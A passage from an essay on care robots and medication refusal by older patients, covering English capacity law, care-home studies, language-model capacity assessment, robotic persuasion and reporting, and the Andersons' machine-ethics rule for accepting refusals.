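Before losing capacity, a person may have made an advance decision refusing a treatment, which carers cannot override by appealing to her best interests. She may instead have signed a lasting power of attorney, a document that lets someone she trusts decide about her welfare once she no longer can. The attorney can accept or refuse treatment for her, but can refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document expressly allows it. The Court of Protection, which hears cases about people without capacity, can also appoint a deputy.

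If none of these arrangements covers the decision, the person who gives the care may act, as long as they have taken reasonable steps to establish that the patient lacks capacity and reasonably believe that the act is in her best interests. For an evening tablet, that person may be the nurse. Ruth's daughter has no automatic right to decide, but the nurse should ask for her views where practicable. For serious medical treatment, someone with no family, friends or legal representative must have an independent advocate, as East Sussex County Council's *A guide to the Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains.

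"Best interests" covers more than health. Whoever decides must consider whether and when the patient is likely to regain capacity, her past and present wishes and feelings, and the values that would have guided her. Her refusal no longer settles the matter, but it is still evidence of what she wants. If Ruth lost capacity next year, her years of complaints about dizziness would be a reason to look for another drug. Carers must also ask whether they could achieve the same purpose in a way that restricts the patient less.

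The rules are stricter for restraint, which includes using or threatening force to make a patient do something she resists. The carer must reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the patient, and the restraint must be proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is. Two missed blood-pressure tablets would rarely come close to justifying it.

Under the Act, a welfare attorney must be an individual aged 18 or over, so Ruth could not appoint her robot. The protection for carers would not fit the robot well either, because it depends on what someone reasonably believes, and a timer has no beliefs about Ruth's interests. If the timer released a dose that she had refused, the question would probably be what the person who chose the setting reasonably believed.

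### Refusals in two Melbourne homes

Carers do not always follow such a careful sequence. Between November 2024 and spring 2025, Garratt and colleagues interviewed ten care workers (seven of them registered nurses), nine residents and seven family members about refused medicines. They recruited participants from two aged care homes in Melbourne and through a national organisation for people with dementia. People with mild or moderate cognitive impairment could take part, but those with severe dementia could not.

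The workers met refusals every day, though from different residents. Every worker mentioned ways of working around a refusal, while insisting that they could not force anyone. They usually began by asking why and explaining what the medicine was for, partly hoping to change the resident's mind. If that failed, they came back, often up to three times, perhaps with breakfast or a different colleague. One worker would negotiate, giving up on the paracetamol to get the resident to take a blood thinner or a blood-pressure tablet.

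Some workers also told small lies. One would tell a resident that a relative had paid for the medicine and that she should not waste it. Others crushed tablets into yoghurt, tea or juice without the resident's knowledge, which is called covert medication.

Coming back later after a refusal can be respectful. One worker thought a woman in dementia care had refused a tablet because the worker was new to her. If so, sending a familiar nurse would remove the obstacle. But the third visit is harder to refuse than the first. Garratt and colleagues could not establish whether staff used the stronger methods only on residents who lacked capacity. They call one theme "Competent to say yes, but not to say no" because staff tended to question a resident's competence when she refused but not when she agreed.

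A study of two homes cannot show how common these practices are. The residents who took part had either never refused a medicine or had refused and found that staff respected their decision, so nearly all the evidence about the stronger methods comes from staff. The residents most likely to be given medicine covertly were also the least likely to be in the study. Still, staff had little reason to invent practices that reflect badly on them, and earlier studies going back about twenty years also found covert medication in care homes.

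### Medicine hidden in food

Covert medication is easiest to justify when a patient cannot understand what a tablet is for, needs it badly and becomes frightened whenever someone offers it. Hiding it in yoghurt may spare her a daily struggle. But it removes her chance to refuse, and if she finds out she may stop trusting her food. Crushing tablets is also risky, because a crushed slow-release tablet can deliver a whole day's dose at once. Garratt and colleagues report that staff may have little training in which tablets they can safely crush.

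The Mental Capacity Act's general rules on care do not mention covert medication, so a nurse in England who is considering it must meet the ordinary conditions. If the patient has capacity for the decision, the nurse cannot meet them, and hiding the tablet overrides a valid refusal. If the patient lacks capacity, the nurse must first ask whether she still needs the drug and whether she would accept it as a liquid, at a different time or from a familiar colleague. The nurse should consult the people close to the patient and must respect a valid advance decision. An attorney or deputy with authority over the treatment can refuse it, although carers may act to prevent a serious deterioration while they ask the court to decide.

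A hidden blood-pressure tablet probably does not count as restraint, since it involves no force, threat or limit on movement. A hidden sedative that keeps someone in her chair is much closer to restraint.

Several Melbourne workers said covert medication needed approval from the family or the prescriber. Australian homes work under different laws, but Garratt and colleagues found no clear international guidance and reported that homes usually have to write their own policies. It was also unclear whether staff sought approval each time or relied on a standing permission. A standing permission is risky for someone whose capacity comes and goes, because staff may keep hiding her tablets on days when she could decide for herself.

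### What a machine can establish

A dispenser's record that it released a dose is weak evidence that the patient swallowed it. People hide tablets or spit them out, and one Melbourne resident had seen others throw them over their shoulders. Even a camera cannot show why a patient did not take her tablet. A robot that can hold a conversation might learn whether she forgot, faced a practical obstacle or was unhappy with the side effects. It is harder to say whether the robot could also judge her capacity to decide, though researchers have begun to test software on parts of that assessment.

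Aydogan and colleagues gave three language models the cases of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had referred to one hospital. A board of three specialists had examined each person and recommended full guardianship, a lesser measure or none. The researchers turned the files into standard written summaries, removed the board's conclusions and asked each model to choose among the same options. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with the board in 86.3 percent of cases. In a repeat test about a month later, the models gave the same answers as before at least 94 percent of the time.

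This result is less impressive than it looks because the board recommended full guardianship in 65.8 percent of cases, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 65.8 percent. The models did worst on the 27 people for whom the board had recommended Article 408, the measure that a person requests for herself. They got only about 30 percent of these right and mostly recommended full guardianship instead, which would have taken too much freedom from people who still had some ability to manage.

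The summaries were partly at fault because they left out whether the person had asked for guardianship, and Article 408 depends on that request. Aydogan and colleagues think that the models also gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities that people had kept. Specialists who checked the models' reasoning against preset safety criteria flagged only 4 of 702 answers, which suggests that a wrong recommendation can come with a justification that looks sound. Newer models may do better than the ones the researchers tested in the winter of 2025–26, but they would still need the missing facts, and someone would have to get those by talking to the person.

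Another approach is to look for warning signs in hospital records. *Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients* (Sandlin, Arze and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 51,195 emergency patients aged 65 or over in Boston. Its model combines clues such as vital signs, urgency, arrival by ambulance and the patient's main complaint, which a language model had sorted into categories. To test the model, three clinicians read 2,000 patients' records and judged whether each patient had capacity.

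The model scored about 0.855 on the usual measure of discrimination. Given one patient whom the clinicians had judged to lack capacity and one whom they had judged to have it, it would rank the first as the greater risk about 86 percent of the time. Its probabilities were much less useful. Its Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, was about 0.224 even after an adjustment to improve it. Lower is better, and giving every patient a probability of 50 percent would score 0.25.

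The test was also easier than real life, because Sandlin and colleagues left out every patient on whom the clinicians disagreed or felt unsure. The clinicians had used some of the same information as the model, so the two could agree and both be wrong about the patient. When the researchers limited alerts to 15 percent of patients, the model found only a minority of those the clinicians had judged to lack capacity. Sandlin and colleagues present the model as a way to choose patients for a proper assessment, and it could be useful for that. They point out that emergency staff often begin a formal assessment only after a patient refuses recommended care, so a screening tool might also draw attention to confused patients who accept it.

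Software can already extract a good deal of information from an interview. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, ten language models rated symptoms from transcripts of three simulated psychiatric interviews. The best two reached an accuracy of 0.72, higher than that of most of the 108 early-career clinicians who rated recordings of the same interviews. The models also marked items as "not assessable" more readily, while the clinicians tended to report symptoms that were not there. That caution would be useful in a care robot, but a list of symptoms does not show whether a patient can weigh the risk of a stroke against the risk of a fall.

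None of these three systems did what the English test requires, which is to assess a real patient in conversation about a real treatment, with help to understand it. A robot in Ruth's kitchen could still record useful evidence, such as that she gave the same clear reason for refusing on four evenings, or that she has not recognised her tablets since Tuesday. The first record would support her refusal. After the second, a nurse or doctor should see her quickly, because sudden confusion can be a sign of serious illness. Neither record would entitle the robot to declare that she lacks capacity.

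### Deciding with other people's help

So far, autonomy has meant that Ruth decides for herself. Philosophers who defend relational autonomy think this leaves out how people become able to decide. They argue that the ability to run one's own life develops through relationships and depends on support, so depending on others does not in itself reduce autonomy. Ruth may reach a firmer decision about her tablet after talking to her daughter and a nurse than she would by reading a leaflet alone. English law partly reflects this view, since it requires people to try to help her decide before they conclude that she is unable to.

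A robot can be part of that support. *Relational autonomy with robots* (Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà, 2026) describes a study of a robotic arm called Nyam in a Barcelona hospital for older people and palliative patients. It fed yoghurt to nine patients with severely limited movement, once a day for five days. Three patients started each spoonful with a button, three did so by looking at the robot and opening their mouths, and three used a version that also spoke. The researchers observed one late meal with each patient and interviewed all nine.

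The patients spoke very positively about their autonomy and well-being, and the three versions of the robot made no noticeable difference. Yet the robot offered very little autonomy if that means having more choices. One man asked for custard but got fat-free yoghurt because the arm could not yet serve custard. Engineers needed about 20 minutes, and sometimes 45, to adjust the machine before a meal. Patients then took at least ten minutes to eat half to three-quarters of a pot.

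Vallès-Peris and colleagues attribute this to the company the robot brought. An engineer, a nurse and a care assistant came with it to every meal, and it attracted curious roommates, visiting grandchildren and even a hospital director. An 86-year-old woman first said that she did not like the robot, but when asked whether she would like to go on eating with it, she said yes, "with many people", and made clear that she meant the visitors. They call this capacity to connect with others the robot's "heteronomy", and argue that it strengthened the patients' autonomy by strengthening the network that cared for them.

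It is just as plausible that the patients enjoyed the company. Enjoying visits is a benefit, but it is different from having more control over one's life, and these patients could negotiate almost nothing about the meal. Vallès-Peris and colleagues acknowledge that people often respond well because researchers are paying attention to them. Two of the three researchers also belonged to the team that built the robot. The hospital left out patients with dementia, for whom support in deciding matters most.

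Relational autonomy also makes it harder to say when other people's influence on a patient is too much, because that influence can be part of the patient's autonomy. A daughter is part of Ruth's network whether she helps Ruth think or wears her down. Vallès-Peris and colleagues accept that relationships can constrain people as well as support them. Machines can also do both. *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era* (Li, 2022) gives the example of a robot that stops its user from leaving a building. The robot may protect someone who cannot judge the danger outside, but it also takes away her freedom. A reasonable check on any helper, human or mechanical, is whether Ruth finds it as easy to say no after the help as to say yes.

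The Barcelona robot brought at least three people to the bedside at every meal, whereas the Finnish dispenser ended most medicine visits. If talking to a nurse is part of what enables Ruth to decide about her tablets, a health service that replaces the nurse's visits with a robot needs to provide that conversation another way.

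## Reminding, persuading, reporting and forcing

Suppose that Ruth leaves her evening tablet in the tray for a third night. A robot might respond in eight ways, listed here roughly in order of how much they take from her:

1. Reminding her takes a moment of her attention.
2. Explaining what the tablet does takes a few minutes and may worry her.
3. Persuading her puts pressure on her choice.
4. Repeating the request until she gives in takes her peace and quiet and wears down her refusal.
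5. Reporting the missed dose to a carer takes away her control over who knows about it.
6. Withholding something she has asked for, such as her television programme, takes away a thing she wants.
7. Deceiving her takes away facts that she needs in order to decide.
8. Forcing her takes away control of her own body.

The order can change with the circumstances. A report to a daughter who then pushes for a care home could be far worse for Ruth than an evening without television.

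In Robohub's *Survey* (2016), two researchers asked readers of the robotics website to judge a similar case. Annie, an elderly woman living at home, has a robot whose primary duty is to guarantee her safety and well-being, and she refuses her medication. The researchers asked which responses by the robot would be permissible, given various consequences for her health, and framed the problem as weighing its duty of care against Annie's privacy and autonomy. Separating privacy from autonomy helps because reporting her refusal mainly affects her privacy, while pressure and force affect her autonomy.

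The scenario leaves out why Annie refuses and whether she has the capacity to decide, and the right response depends on both. The researchers hoped to learn whether people agree on a set of rules for the robot, but readers chose whether to answer, so their replies could not represent patients in general. Even complete agreement would show only that people consider the rules legitimate.

### From reminding to nagging

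A reminder is easy to justify when Ruth means to take her tablet and wants help remembering. Once she has answered that it makes her dizzy, she clearly hasn't forgotten it, so a second chime is a request to change her mind.

An explanation is justified if Ruth may be missing something that matters to her decision. For example, she may not know that some blood-pressure drugs can cause a sharp rise in pressure when a patient stops them suddenly. A fair explanation includes the reasons against the tablet as well as those for it, and it becomes persuasion when the robot selects which reasons to give or how to present them. In the invented figures used earlier, the tablet lowers Ruth's risk of a stroke from 10 to 7 percent. A robot could tell her that it prevents three strokes among a hundred women like her, or that it cuts her risk by 30 percent. Both are true, but the second sounds more impressive.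 In the same example, the tablet also raises her risk of a broken hip by 50 percent, from 6 to 9 percent, and a robot with an adherence target might well leave that out.

Persuasion can still be acceptable. Nurses encourage patients all the time, and Ruth may welcome encouragement if she can easily say no. How easily she can say no depends on the technique. Researchers deliberately give robots the techniques people use on each other, as Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues did in *Effective Persuasion Strategies for Socially Assistive Robots*.

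One such technique is to appeal to the relationship. *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (Xu, van der Horst and colleagues, 2025) tested it with Misty, a desktop robot 36 centimetres tall with big eyes and a childlike voice. Each of the 135 participants, who averaged about 25 years old, sat on a sofa and played a guessing game with Misty for about ten minutes while an experimenter secretly controlled the robot. Misty then announced a five-minute break and encouraged them to walk around. With 68 participants it used lines such as "It would make me happy if you could stand up and walk around", and with the other 67 it cited research on the health benefits of active breaks.

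The people who heard the appeal to their relationship with Misty stayed active longer. Sixty-six people from the first round of the experiment came back a week later. The second meeting did not strengthen their relationship with the robot, but people who felt more attached to it responded more to the health appeal. Attachment may make even plain health advice more persuasive, or people who warm to robots may be more cooperative.

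By contrast, in an earlier study that Xu and colleagues describe, participants who only watched videos of a robot found the relationship appeals less appropriate than the health appeals. They also felt less inclined to change their habits and showed more reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to threaten one's freedom. The results do not strictly conflict, because the video study measured intentions and the later one measured behaviour. Worryingly, though, an appeal that people think improper when they watch it might still work on them face to face. If so, getting Ruth to swallow the tablet would be poor evidence that she accepted the robot's methods.

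The experiment had no group that heard about the break without an appeal, so it cannot show how much either appeal added. Misty also looked slightly concerned during the relationship appeals and neutral during the others, which may account for some of the difference in their effects. Spending five minutes on their feet was little trouble for these young adults, whereas Ruth has a reason to avoid her tablet. It would also be wrong for a robot to use Misty's line on Ruth, because this kind of persuasion is partly deception. On the usual view, a robot like Misty has no happiness to gain, so Ruth might take the tablet to spare feelings that do not exist.

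A robot may be less effective when it sounds like someone in charge. OpenGov Asia's report on an experiment in Toronto advises designers to present social robots as cooperative peers and avoid a dominant manner. It suggests that men in particular may see an authoritative robot as a threat to their status or autonomy. Xu and colleagues cite experiments with a game in which people were more likely to change a decision when the robot said the change would make it happy than when it gave more logical arguments. All of this is about what works, and Ruth may find a friendly robot's pressure harder to notice than a bossy one's.

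Misty's lines came from a script, so a nurse or an ethics board could have checked each one beforehand. A robot that runs on a language model composes its own arguments. Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) piloted a method for studying how such robots influence decisions, varying the robot's appearance and the information it had about itself. The pilot tested whether the method was feasible and analysed the conversations qualitatively, so it did not measure how far these robots can sway people. A health service that wanted to use such a robot would at least need to read samples of its conversations with patients.

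Asking Ruth again is still persuasion if each attempt gives her something new to consider, such as taking the dose later or calling her doctor about a lower one. Once the robot has nothing new to offer, asking again only makes it unpleasant to refuse. A nurse who has asked three times has other patients to see, but a robot can go on all night, so someone has to limit how often it asks. Only Ruth should be able to raise that limit, by asking the robot to nag her. If the robot warns Ruth that it will have to tell her daughter, it is using a report as a threat.

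### Who learns about the missed tablet

A report gives somebody else the means to act, though it can seem mild because it doesn't make Ruth take the tablet. A nurse might ring about the dizziness and get the prescription changed, which is what Ruth needs. Her daughter might start phoning every evening. She might also bring the log to a family discussion about whether Ruth can go on living alone, and Ruth would then have to answer for a record she may never have seen.

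Reporting is easiest to justify when Ruth has agreed to it and the message goes to someone who can deal with the problem. She could agree that the robot reports missed doses and her reasons to her nurse, and that it reports nothing to her daughter. A general consent to "share data with carers", signed on the day the robot arrived, would not show that she had agreed to either condition. Without her agreement, a report needs a stronger reason, such as a medicine that is dangerous to miss or signs of sudden confusion.

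The wording of a report can also affect how others treat a patient. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2020), in *Assistive robots for the social management of health*, describe an experiment they ran with a colleague. Participants judged a scene in which a robot summarised a patient's progress during a conversation with a health professional. The robot focused either on how well the patient had followed the treatment plan or on the patient's choices and difficulties. When it focused on choices and difficulties, participants thought the patient more competent, honest and self-disciplined, and less hostile and disorganised. Scenes about dieting, dance lessons and job training produced the same result.

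The patients in these scenes were fictional, but Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz also cite research in which doctors recommended more follow-up visits for simulated patients who seemed likeable and competent. "Non-compliant, three doses" and "left three doses because they make her dizzy" would both be accurate about Ruth, but they might lead to different care. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz see an opportunity for robots to improve how others perceive patients. The same influence can also harm a patient's reputation, and Ruth will not be there to correct the record when her doctor reads it.

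Even people who work together may want different things from a report. For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) held interviews and two focus groups at a Swiss nursing home, with 23 participants in all, about a planned robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and accompany them to the therapy room. For one resident, trust meant being sure that anything he or she told the robot would stay confidential. Care staff generally agreed about confidentiality but made an exception for residents' physical and psychological condition, which covers much of what a resident might want to keep private. Therapists wanted a message whenever a resident refused a session.

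Zhong and Schmiedel recommend that the robot ask for a resident's consent before telling staff that she feels unwell. If she refuses therapy, however, they want the robot to accept her refusal and then notify staff, who can intervene if necessary. A therapist may therefore visit her soon after she refuses. This can help her, since the therapist may understand an objection that the robot missed. But unless she knows that the robot will notify staff, she cannot tell what her refusal will lead to.

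They also summarise an earlier study of a camera that detects falls in the bathroom. The medical staff in that study thought filming should stop as soon as the older person asked, while the caregivers thought watching was part of their duty. A consent form that names only "the care team" would hide this difference from the person on camera.

### Withholding, and who owns the robot

A record of missed doses becomes a means of control when something Ruth wants depends on it. A robot connected to her television could keep it off until her medication tray was empty. Withholding something is easiest to justify when it is dangerous and clinicians control its supply, as with a second dose of a strong painkiller. Television is unrelated to Ruth's blood pressure, so turning it off would punish a capable woman for a choice she is entitled to make.

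Food and drink are harder cases. *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (Robohub, 2015) reports the results of an online poll about two of them, run by the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank. In one, Emma, 68, is an alcoholic in poor health who cannot fetch things for herself. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she tells her robot to bring her a drink. In the other, Jack, 42, is severely obese and has lost the use of his right side after a stroke. His doctor recommends a healthy diet, but he tells his robot to bring him junk food.

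The poll drew 325 responses. More than three-quarters of respondents thought a robot owned by the patient should obey at least some of the time, but fewer than half thought so if someone else owned it. Almost half of those who answered "always" for a robot owned by the patient changed to "never" for one owned by someone else. Yet when asked directly whether the robot's decision should depend on who owned it, respondents split evenly.

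The respondents were self-selected and probably more interested in robots than most people, so the percentages cannot represent the public. The shift in their answers is more informative, because the same people judged both kinds of ownership. But asking the question twice with only the owner changed may have suggested to them that the owner should matter.

A robot's owner, such as a hospital that lends one to Emma, can decide what it will carry, just as a neighbour can decline to buy her gin, but neither gains the right to decide whether she drinks. Emma's case is difficult because she cannot reach the cupboard herself, so if the robot is her only help, its refusal has much the same effect as locking the cupboard. The refusal could also injure her, since a heavy drinker who stops suddenly may have seizures. The same refusal would barely affect Ruth, who can walk to the kitchen.

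If Ruth's daughter paid for the dispenser, she would own it but have no authority over her mother's treatment. But whoever buys a robot often holds the password and chooses the settings, which gives the buyer power over Ruth without a right to use it against her. One respondent to the poll suggested that the patient and the doctor go through the programming together. The settings would then depend on their agreement rather than on who paid.

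*Machine ethics in care* discusses the more ambitious suggestion that a care robot should be a "moral avatar" of its user, designed to act on her moral outlook and so enhance her autonomy. Emma's robot would then serve her even if a hospital had bought it. Its designers would still have to decide which of her wishes it should follow, because she may resolve at breakfast to stop drinking and still want a gin at six. Another respondent proposed that the robot refuse once or twice, with some caring words, and then obey. That might give Emma time to remember her resolution and would leave the decision with her.

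### Deceiving and forcing

Emma can argue with a robot that openly refuses to bring the bottle, but if it falsely tells her the bottle is empty, she won't know there is anything to argue about. The same would be true if Ruth's robot told her that her evening tablet was a vitamin. Ruth can decide about her tablet, so no lie about it is justified, however much the lie might improve her blood pressure.

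Deceiving a patient who cannot make the decision would have to meet the same conditions as hiding medicine in her food. A robot adds a risk, because it may repeat a false story every evening until someone changes the setting, whereas a nurse can see that the story is upsetting the patient and stop telling it.

Hiding a tablet in yoghurt is close to force, since the drug enters the patient's body without her choosing to take it. Open force adds fear and the risk of injury. Someone would have to judge whether it was necessary and proportionate while the patient was resisting, and nobody can make that judgment weeks earlier when choosing the robot's settings.

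### Why some carers want a robot to insist

Zhong and Schmiedel found broad agreement that residents should have the final say on therapy. Their participants were five residents, eight care staff, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. One relative said of the robot, "It should motivate but not decide." Therapists said they try to motivate residents at least twice, and one doubted that a robot could recognise when a few more sentences might help and when they would be useless.

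Family carers in an earlier American study wanted something much firmer. Moharana, Panduro and colleagues (2019), in *Robots for Joy, Robots for Sorrow*, spent six months with dementia support groups and day centres, then asked 13 family carers and three nursing students to design robots. The family carers were aged 62 to 85, and ten were looking after a husband or wife. They built models from foam shapes and added cards for functions such as medication or a video camera.

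A carer whom the researchers call Sandra found managing pills one of her hardest tasks, because the man she cared for did not like taking them. She often told him that the doctor considered them important, so she wanted a robot that spoke in the doctor's voice. Another carer, Kenneth, looked after his wife, who had dementia, cancer and diabetes and wanted more than ten popsicles a day. He imagined a robot that would bring her a few and then firmly tell her that she could have no more until the next day, so that he could sympathise with her instead of arguing. Moharana and colleagues call this role the "bad guy". Another design was a mobile monitor, camouflaged to match its surroundings, that would use video and location tracking to settle arguments.

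Much of the difference between the two studies comes from the situations the participants had in mind. A resident who skips one therapy session can usually go to the next, but a missed dose of medicine may do harm the same day. The Swiss residents could explain their views in an interview, whereas the American carers were thinking of people with dementia, some of whom might lack the capacity to decide whether to take a pill.

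The researchers also set different tasks. Zhong and Schmiedel asked people what mattered to them and showed them cards that defined 14 values, including autonomy and respect. Moharana and colleagues gave carers a problem, such as stopping someone from driving or getting him to bathe, and encouraged bold ideas, plausible or not. People are likely to talk about principles in the first exercise and about relief in the second. A Swiss therapist whose resident refuses can try again or move on to another resident, and goes home at the end of the shift, while Sandra would probably have the same argument at the next dose.

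The two groups were closer on questions of safety. Some of the Swiss care staff wanted to stop residents who could not judge the danger from walking back from therapy alone. Two relatives thought the robot should show some authority, and one added that it must be polite. The American carers wanted the robot to take the blame for decisions that they or a doctor had already made, which might spare both partners a quarrel. They did not claim that a robot had a right to decide.

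This is a benefit, but imitating the doctor's voice is a poor way to get it. If the doctor agrees to record a message and the robot presents it as a recording, the patient hears the doctor's own advice. A robot that answers him in an imitation of that voice suggests that the doctor knows how he is tonight and still wants him to take the pill. Moharana and colleagues themselves warn that a robot that looks or sounds like a doctor or carer could deceive people with dementia and be used to manipulate them.

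None of the people with dementia designed a robot in the American workshops, so the study cannot show whether they would have accepted a "bad guy" in the house. The Swiss study included five residents who would have to live with the robot. Every other group in that study wanted the robot to encourage a reluctant resident before accepting a refusal, but the residents did not ask for this.

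## Rules that tell a robot when to accept a refusal

A good nurse can often tell from a patient's tone that more urging to take a tablet won't help, but a robot's designers have to decide in advance when it should stop. The simplest rule is to set a fixed number of reminders, such as three, followed by an alert, though this treats a vitamin and a heart drug alike. Researchers in machine ethics, who study how to build moral considerations into machines, have tried to make the robot's response depend on how much the patient could lose by refusing.

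Much of this work builds on research by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson. In the 2000s they wrote a program that advised health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal, and they later used its rule in a robot that reminds patients to take their medicines.

### A rule learned from ethicists' verdicts

The Andersons started from a choice that health workers often face when a competent adult rejects a recommended treatment. The worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Three of Beauchamp and Childress's principles bear on this choice: non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. The Andersons treated each as a prima facie duty, which holds unless a stronger duty outweighs it in that case.

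They scored both options on each duty from −2 to +2. For non-maleficence, +2 means the option will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 means it will probably lead to preventable severe harm. Beneficence works the same way for improvements in the patient's quality of life. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. For a decision to be fully autonomous, the patient must understand the situation and be reasonably free from outside pressure and from internal obstacles such as pain or irrational fear.

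The Andersons then gave the program four cases with the correct answers. Each pair of scores shows trying again first and accepting second.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2 / −2 | +2 / −2 | −1 / +2 | Accept |
| A drug that only eases the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0 / 0 | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | Accept |
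| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | Try again |
| Safe surgery to remove a large facial growth, probably because of depression | 0 / 0 | +2 / −2 | −1 / +1 | Try again |

The program worked with the gaps between the two options' scores. In the antibiotic case, trying again wins by 4 on harm and by 4 on benefit, but loses by 3 on autonomy. The Andersons used inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for a general rule that fits every correct example and no incorrect one. They made the incorrect examples by reversing the four answers. The program began by assuming that any option beats any other, then added conditions until only the correct answers satisfied them. Under the rule it reached, a health worker should try again if two conditions hold:

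- Trying again loses by no more than 2 on autonomy.
- Trying again wins by at least 1 on harm or by at least 3 on benefit.

The worker should challenge a refusal only if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would allow some harm or give up a large benefit. The man who refuses the antibiotic is making a fully autonomous decision, so the worker should accept it even though he will probably die.

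The Andersons' dilemma has 18 possible cases, and the rule gave the correct answer in the 14 that were not among the program's training examples. This is a weak test because the Andersons took the correct answers for both the training and the test cases from the same experts, using a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and the judgement of their own project's ethicist. They assumed that other bioethicists would agree.

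Anderson and Anderson (2010), in *Robot Be Good*, describe putting the rule into Nao, a small humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran. Nao could walk to a patient, bring the medicine, talk, and email an overseer, usually a doctor. The overseer enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do, and how long that harm would take to arise. The overseer also enters the most good the dose could do and how long it would take to lose that good. The robot uses these entries to calculate how the scores for acting and for waiting change over time. It reminds the patient once the rule favours reminding, and if the patient disregards the reminder, it emails the overseer once the rule favours that.

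### A painkiller and an urgent drug

The example below shows when the robot's choice changes. It uses the thresholds the program learned, but all its other values are invented. "None", "some" and "considerable" harm or good count as 0, 1 and 2, and the harm or loss increases at a constant rate. Acting scores the current level as a positive number and waiting scores it as a negative number, so the two scores differ by twice the level. On autonomy, acting scores 2 lower than waiting. The calculation for emailing the overseer starts from zero when the patient ignores the reminder.

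One patient refuses a painkiller. Over four hours she loses some benefit, but missing the drug does her no harm. Another patient refuses a drug, and missing it does considerable harm within four hours. To keep the example simple, the second drug has no separate benefit score.

| Hours after the refusal | Painkiller: gap on benefit (3 needed) | Robot's choice | Urgent drug: gap on harm (1 needed) | Robot's choice |
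|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Wait | 0 | Wait |
| 1 | 0.5 | Wait | 1 | Remind again |
| 2 | 1 | Wait | 1, counted from the reminder | Email the overseer |
| 4 | 2 | Wait | Overseer already informed | |

The gap for the painkiller rises no higher than 2, so the robot accepts the refusal. AZoRobotics likewise reports that the robot backs off when missing a dose carries little risk, as with a painkiller. With the urgent drug, the overseer gets the email two hours before the full harm is done.

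The result depends heavily on one entry, the overseer's rating of how much good the painkiller would do. If the overseer had rated this as considerable, because the patient was in severe pain, the gap on benefit would have grown twice as fast. It would have reached 3 after three hours, and the robot would have reminded her again.

The threshold for harm is much lower than the threshold for benefit. On these assumptions, if a patient keeps refusing any drug with at least "some" harm from a missed dose, the gap rises to 2, which eventually leads to an email. Ruth's blood-pressure tablet would probably fall into this group.

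### A condition that dropped out

Anderson and Anderson state that a robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. Unlike the rule the program learned, this one does not require the decision to be less than fully autonomous. They instead assume that the patient is a competent adult.

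The original dilemma also concerned competent adults. This mattered because a competent person can still refuse a drug for a poor reason, such as believing a false rumour. A doctor can ask about the patient's reasons, but the robot cannot learn from the overseer's entries whether Ruth understands what she is refusing.

The learned thresholds make the problem more serious. When a refusal is fully autonomous, trying again scores 3 points worse on autonomy than accepting it, and no amount of harm or benefit can then justify another attempt. A robot that applied those thresholds could email the overseer only if it scored the refusal as less than fully autonomous. In effect, it would have to doubt that any refusal of an important drug was fully autonomous. Under the original rule, the man with religious objections to antibiotics would have been left alone, but the robot would remind him and then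 report him.

The Andersons could reply that a reminder or an email is a small intrusion compared with force, which their robot never uses. They also count reminding too often, or reporting too soon, as a violation of autonomy. Their reply is somewhat convincing for a first email, since the nurse who reads it may learn that the patient has good reasons for refusing. It is less convincing for a man who has already explained his beliefs to his doctor and must explain them again at every dose.

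Their later robots weigh more duties. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) tested the approach in a simulated and a real robot for elder care, using principles drawn from cases on which ethicists agree. Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, list duties that include avoiding harm, looking for signs that the patient is incapacitated, keeping the battery charged, and following a doctor's instructions. The duty to follow a doctor's instructions is harmless if it only means giving the reminder on time. If it also counted against accepting Ruth's refusal, the robot would be giving the doctor's order an authority that it does not have over a capable patient.

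### A reminder robot with adjustable priorities

Because a single rule may not suit every home, Ramanayake and Nallur designed a reminder robot whose ethical priorities people can adjust (*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, 2024). Virtue ethics judges conduct by the character behind it more than by rules, so the robot has a "character" with three settings: how much it favours the resident's autonomy, how much it favours her wellbeing, and how much risk it will accept.

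In a computer simulation used to test the design, a resident postpones a reminder, later acknowledges it, and still does not take the medicine. The robot can then alert a care worker elsewhere, log the missed dose and reset the timer, or remind the resident again. A care worker reads the log several times a week, so logging delays the human response but does not prevent it.

Two fixed rules require the robot to obey the resident's instructions and to report a dose she has acknowledged but not taken. It can break a rule only if two checks allow it. In the first, the robot looks up the most similar cases in a collection judged by a care practitioner with more than ten years' experience. In the second, it tests whether breaking the rule would fit its character.

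Each kind of action has an autonomy score. Obeying the resident scores 1, logging a missed dose scores 0.5, and alerting the care worker scores −0.7. The first follow-up reminder scores −0.1, the second −0.2, and so on, so a reminder doesn't score as low as an alert until the seventh. A separate calculation estimates wellbeing from the importance of the medicine and the number of doses already missed.

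Ramanayake and Nallur tested four versions of the robot on the same six cases. The medicine was a painkiller (low importance), a blood-pressure drug (medium) or insulin (high), and the resident had missed either no earlier doses or two.

| Medicine and earlier missed doses | Favours autonomy, avoids risk | Favours autonomy, accepts risk | Moderate settings | Favours wellbeing, accepts risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
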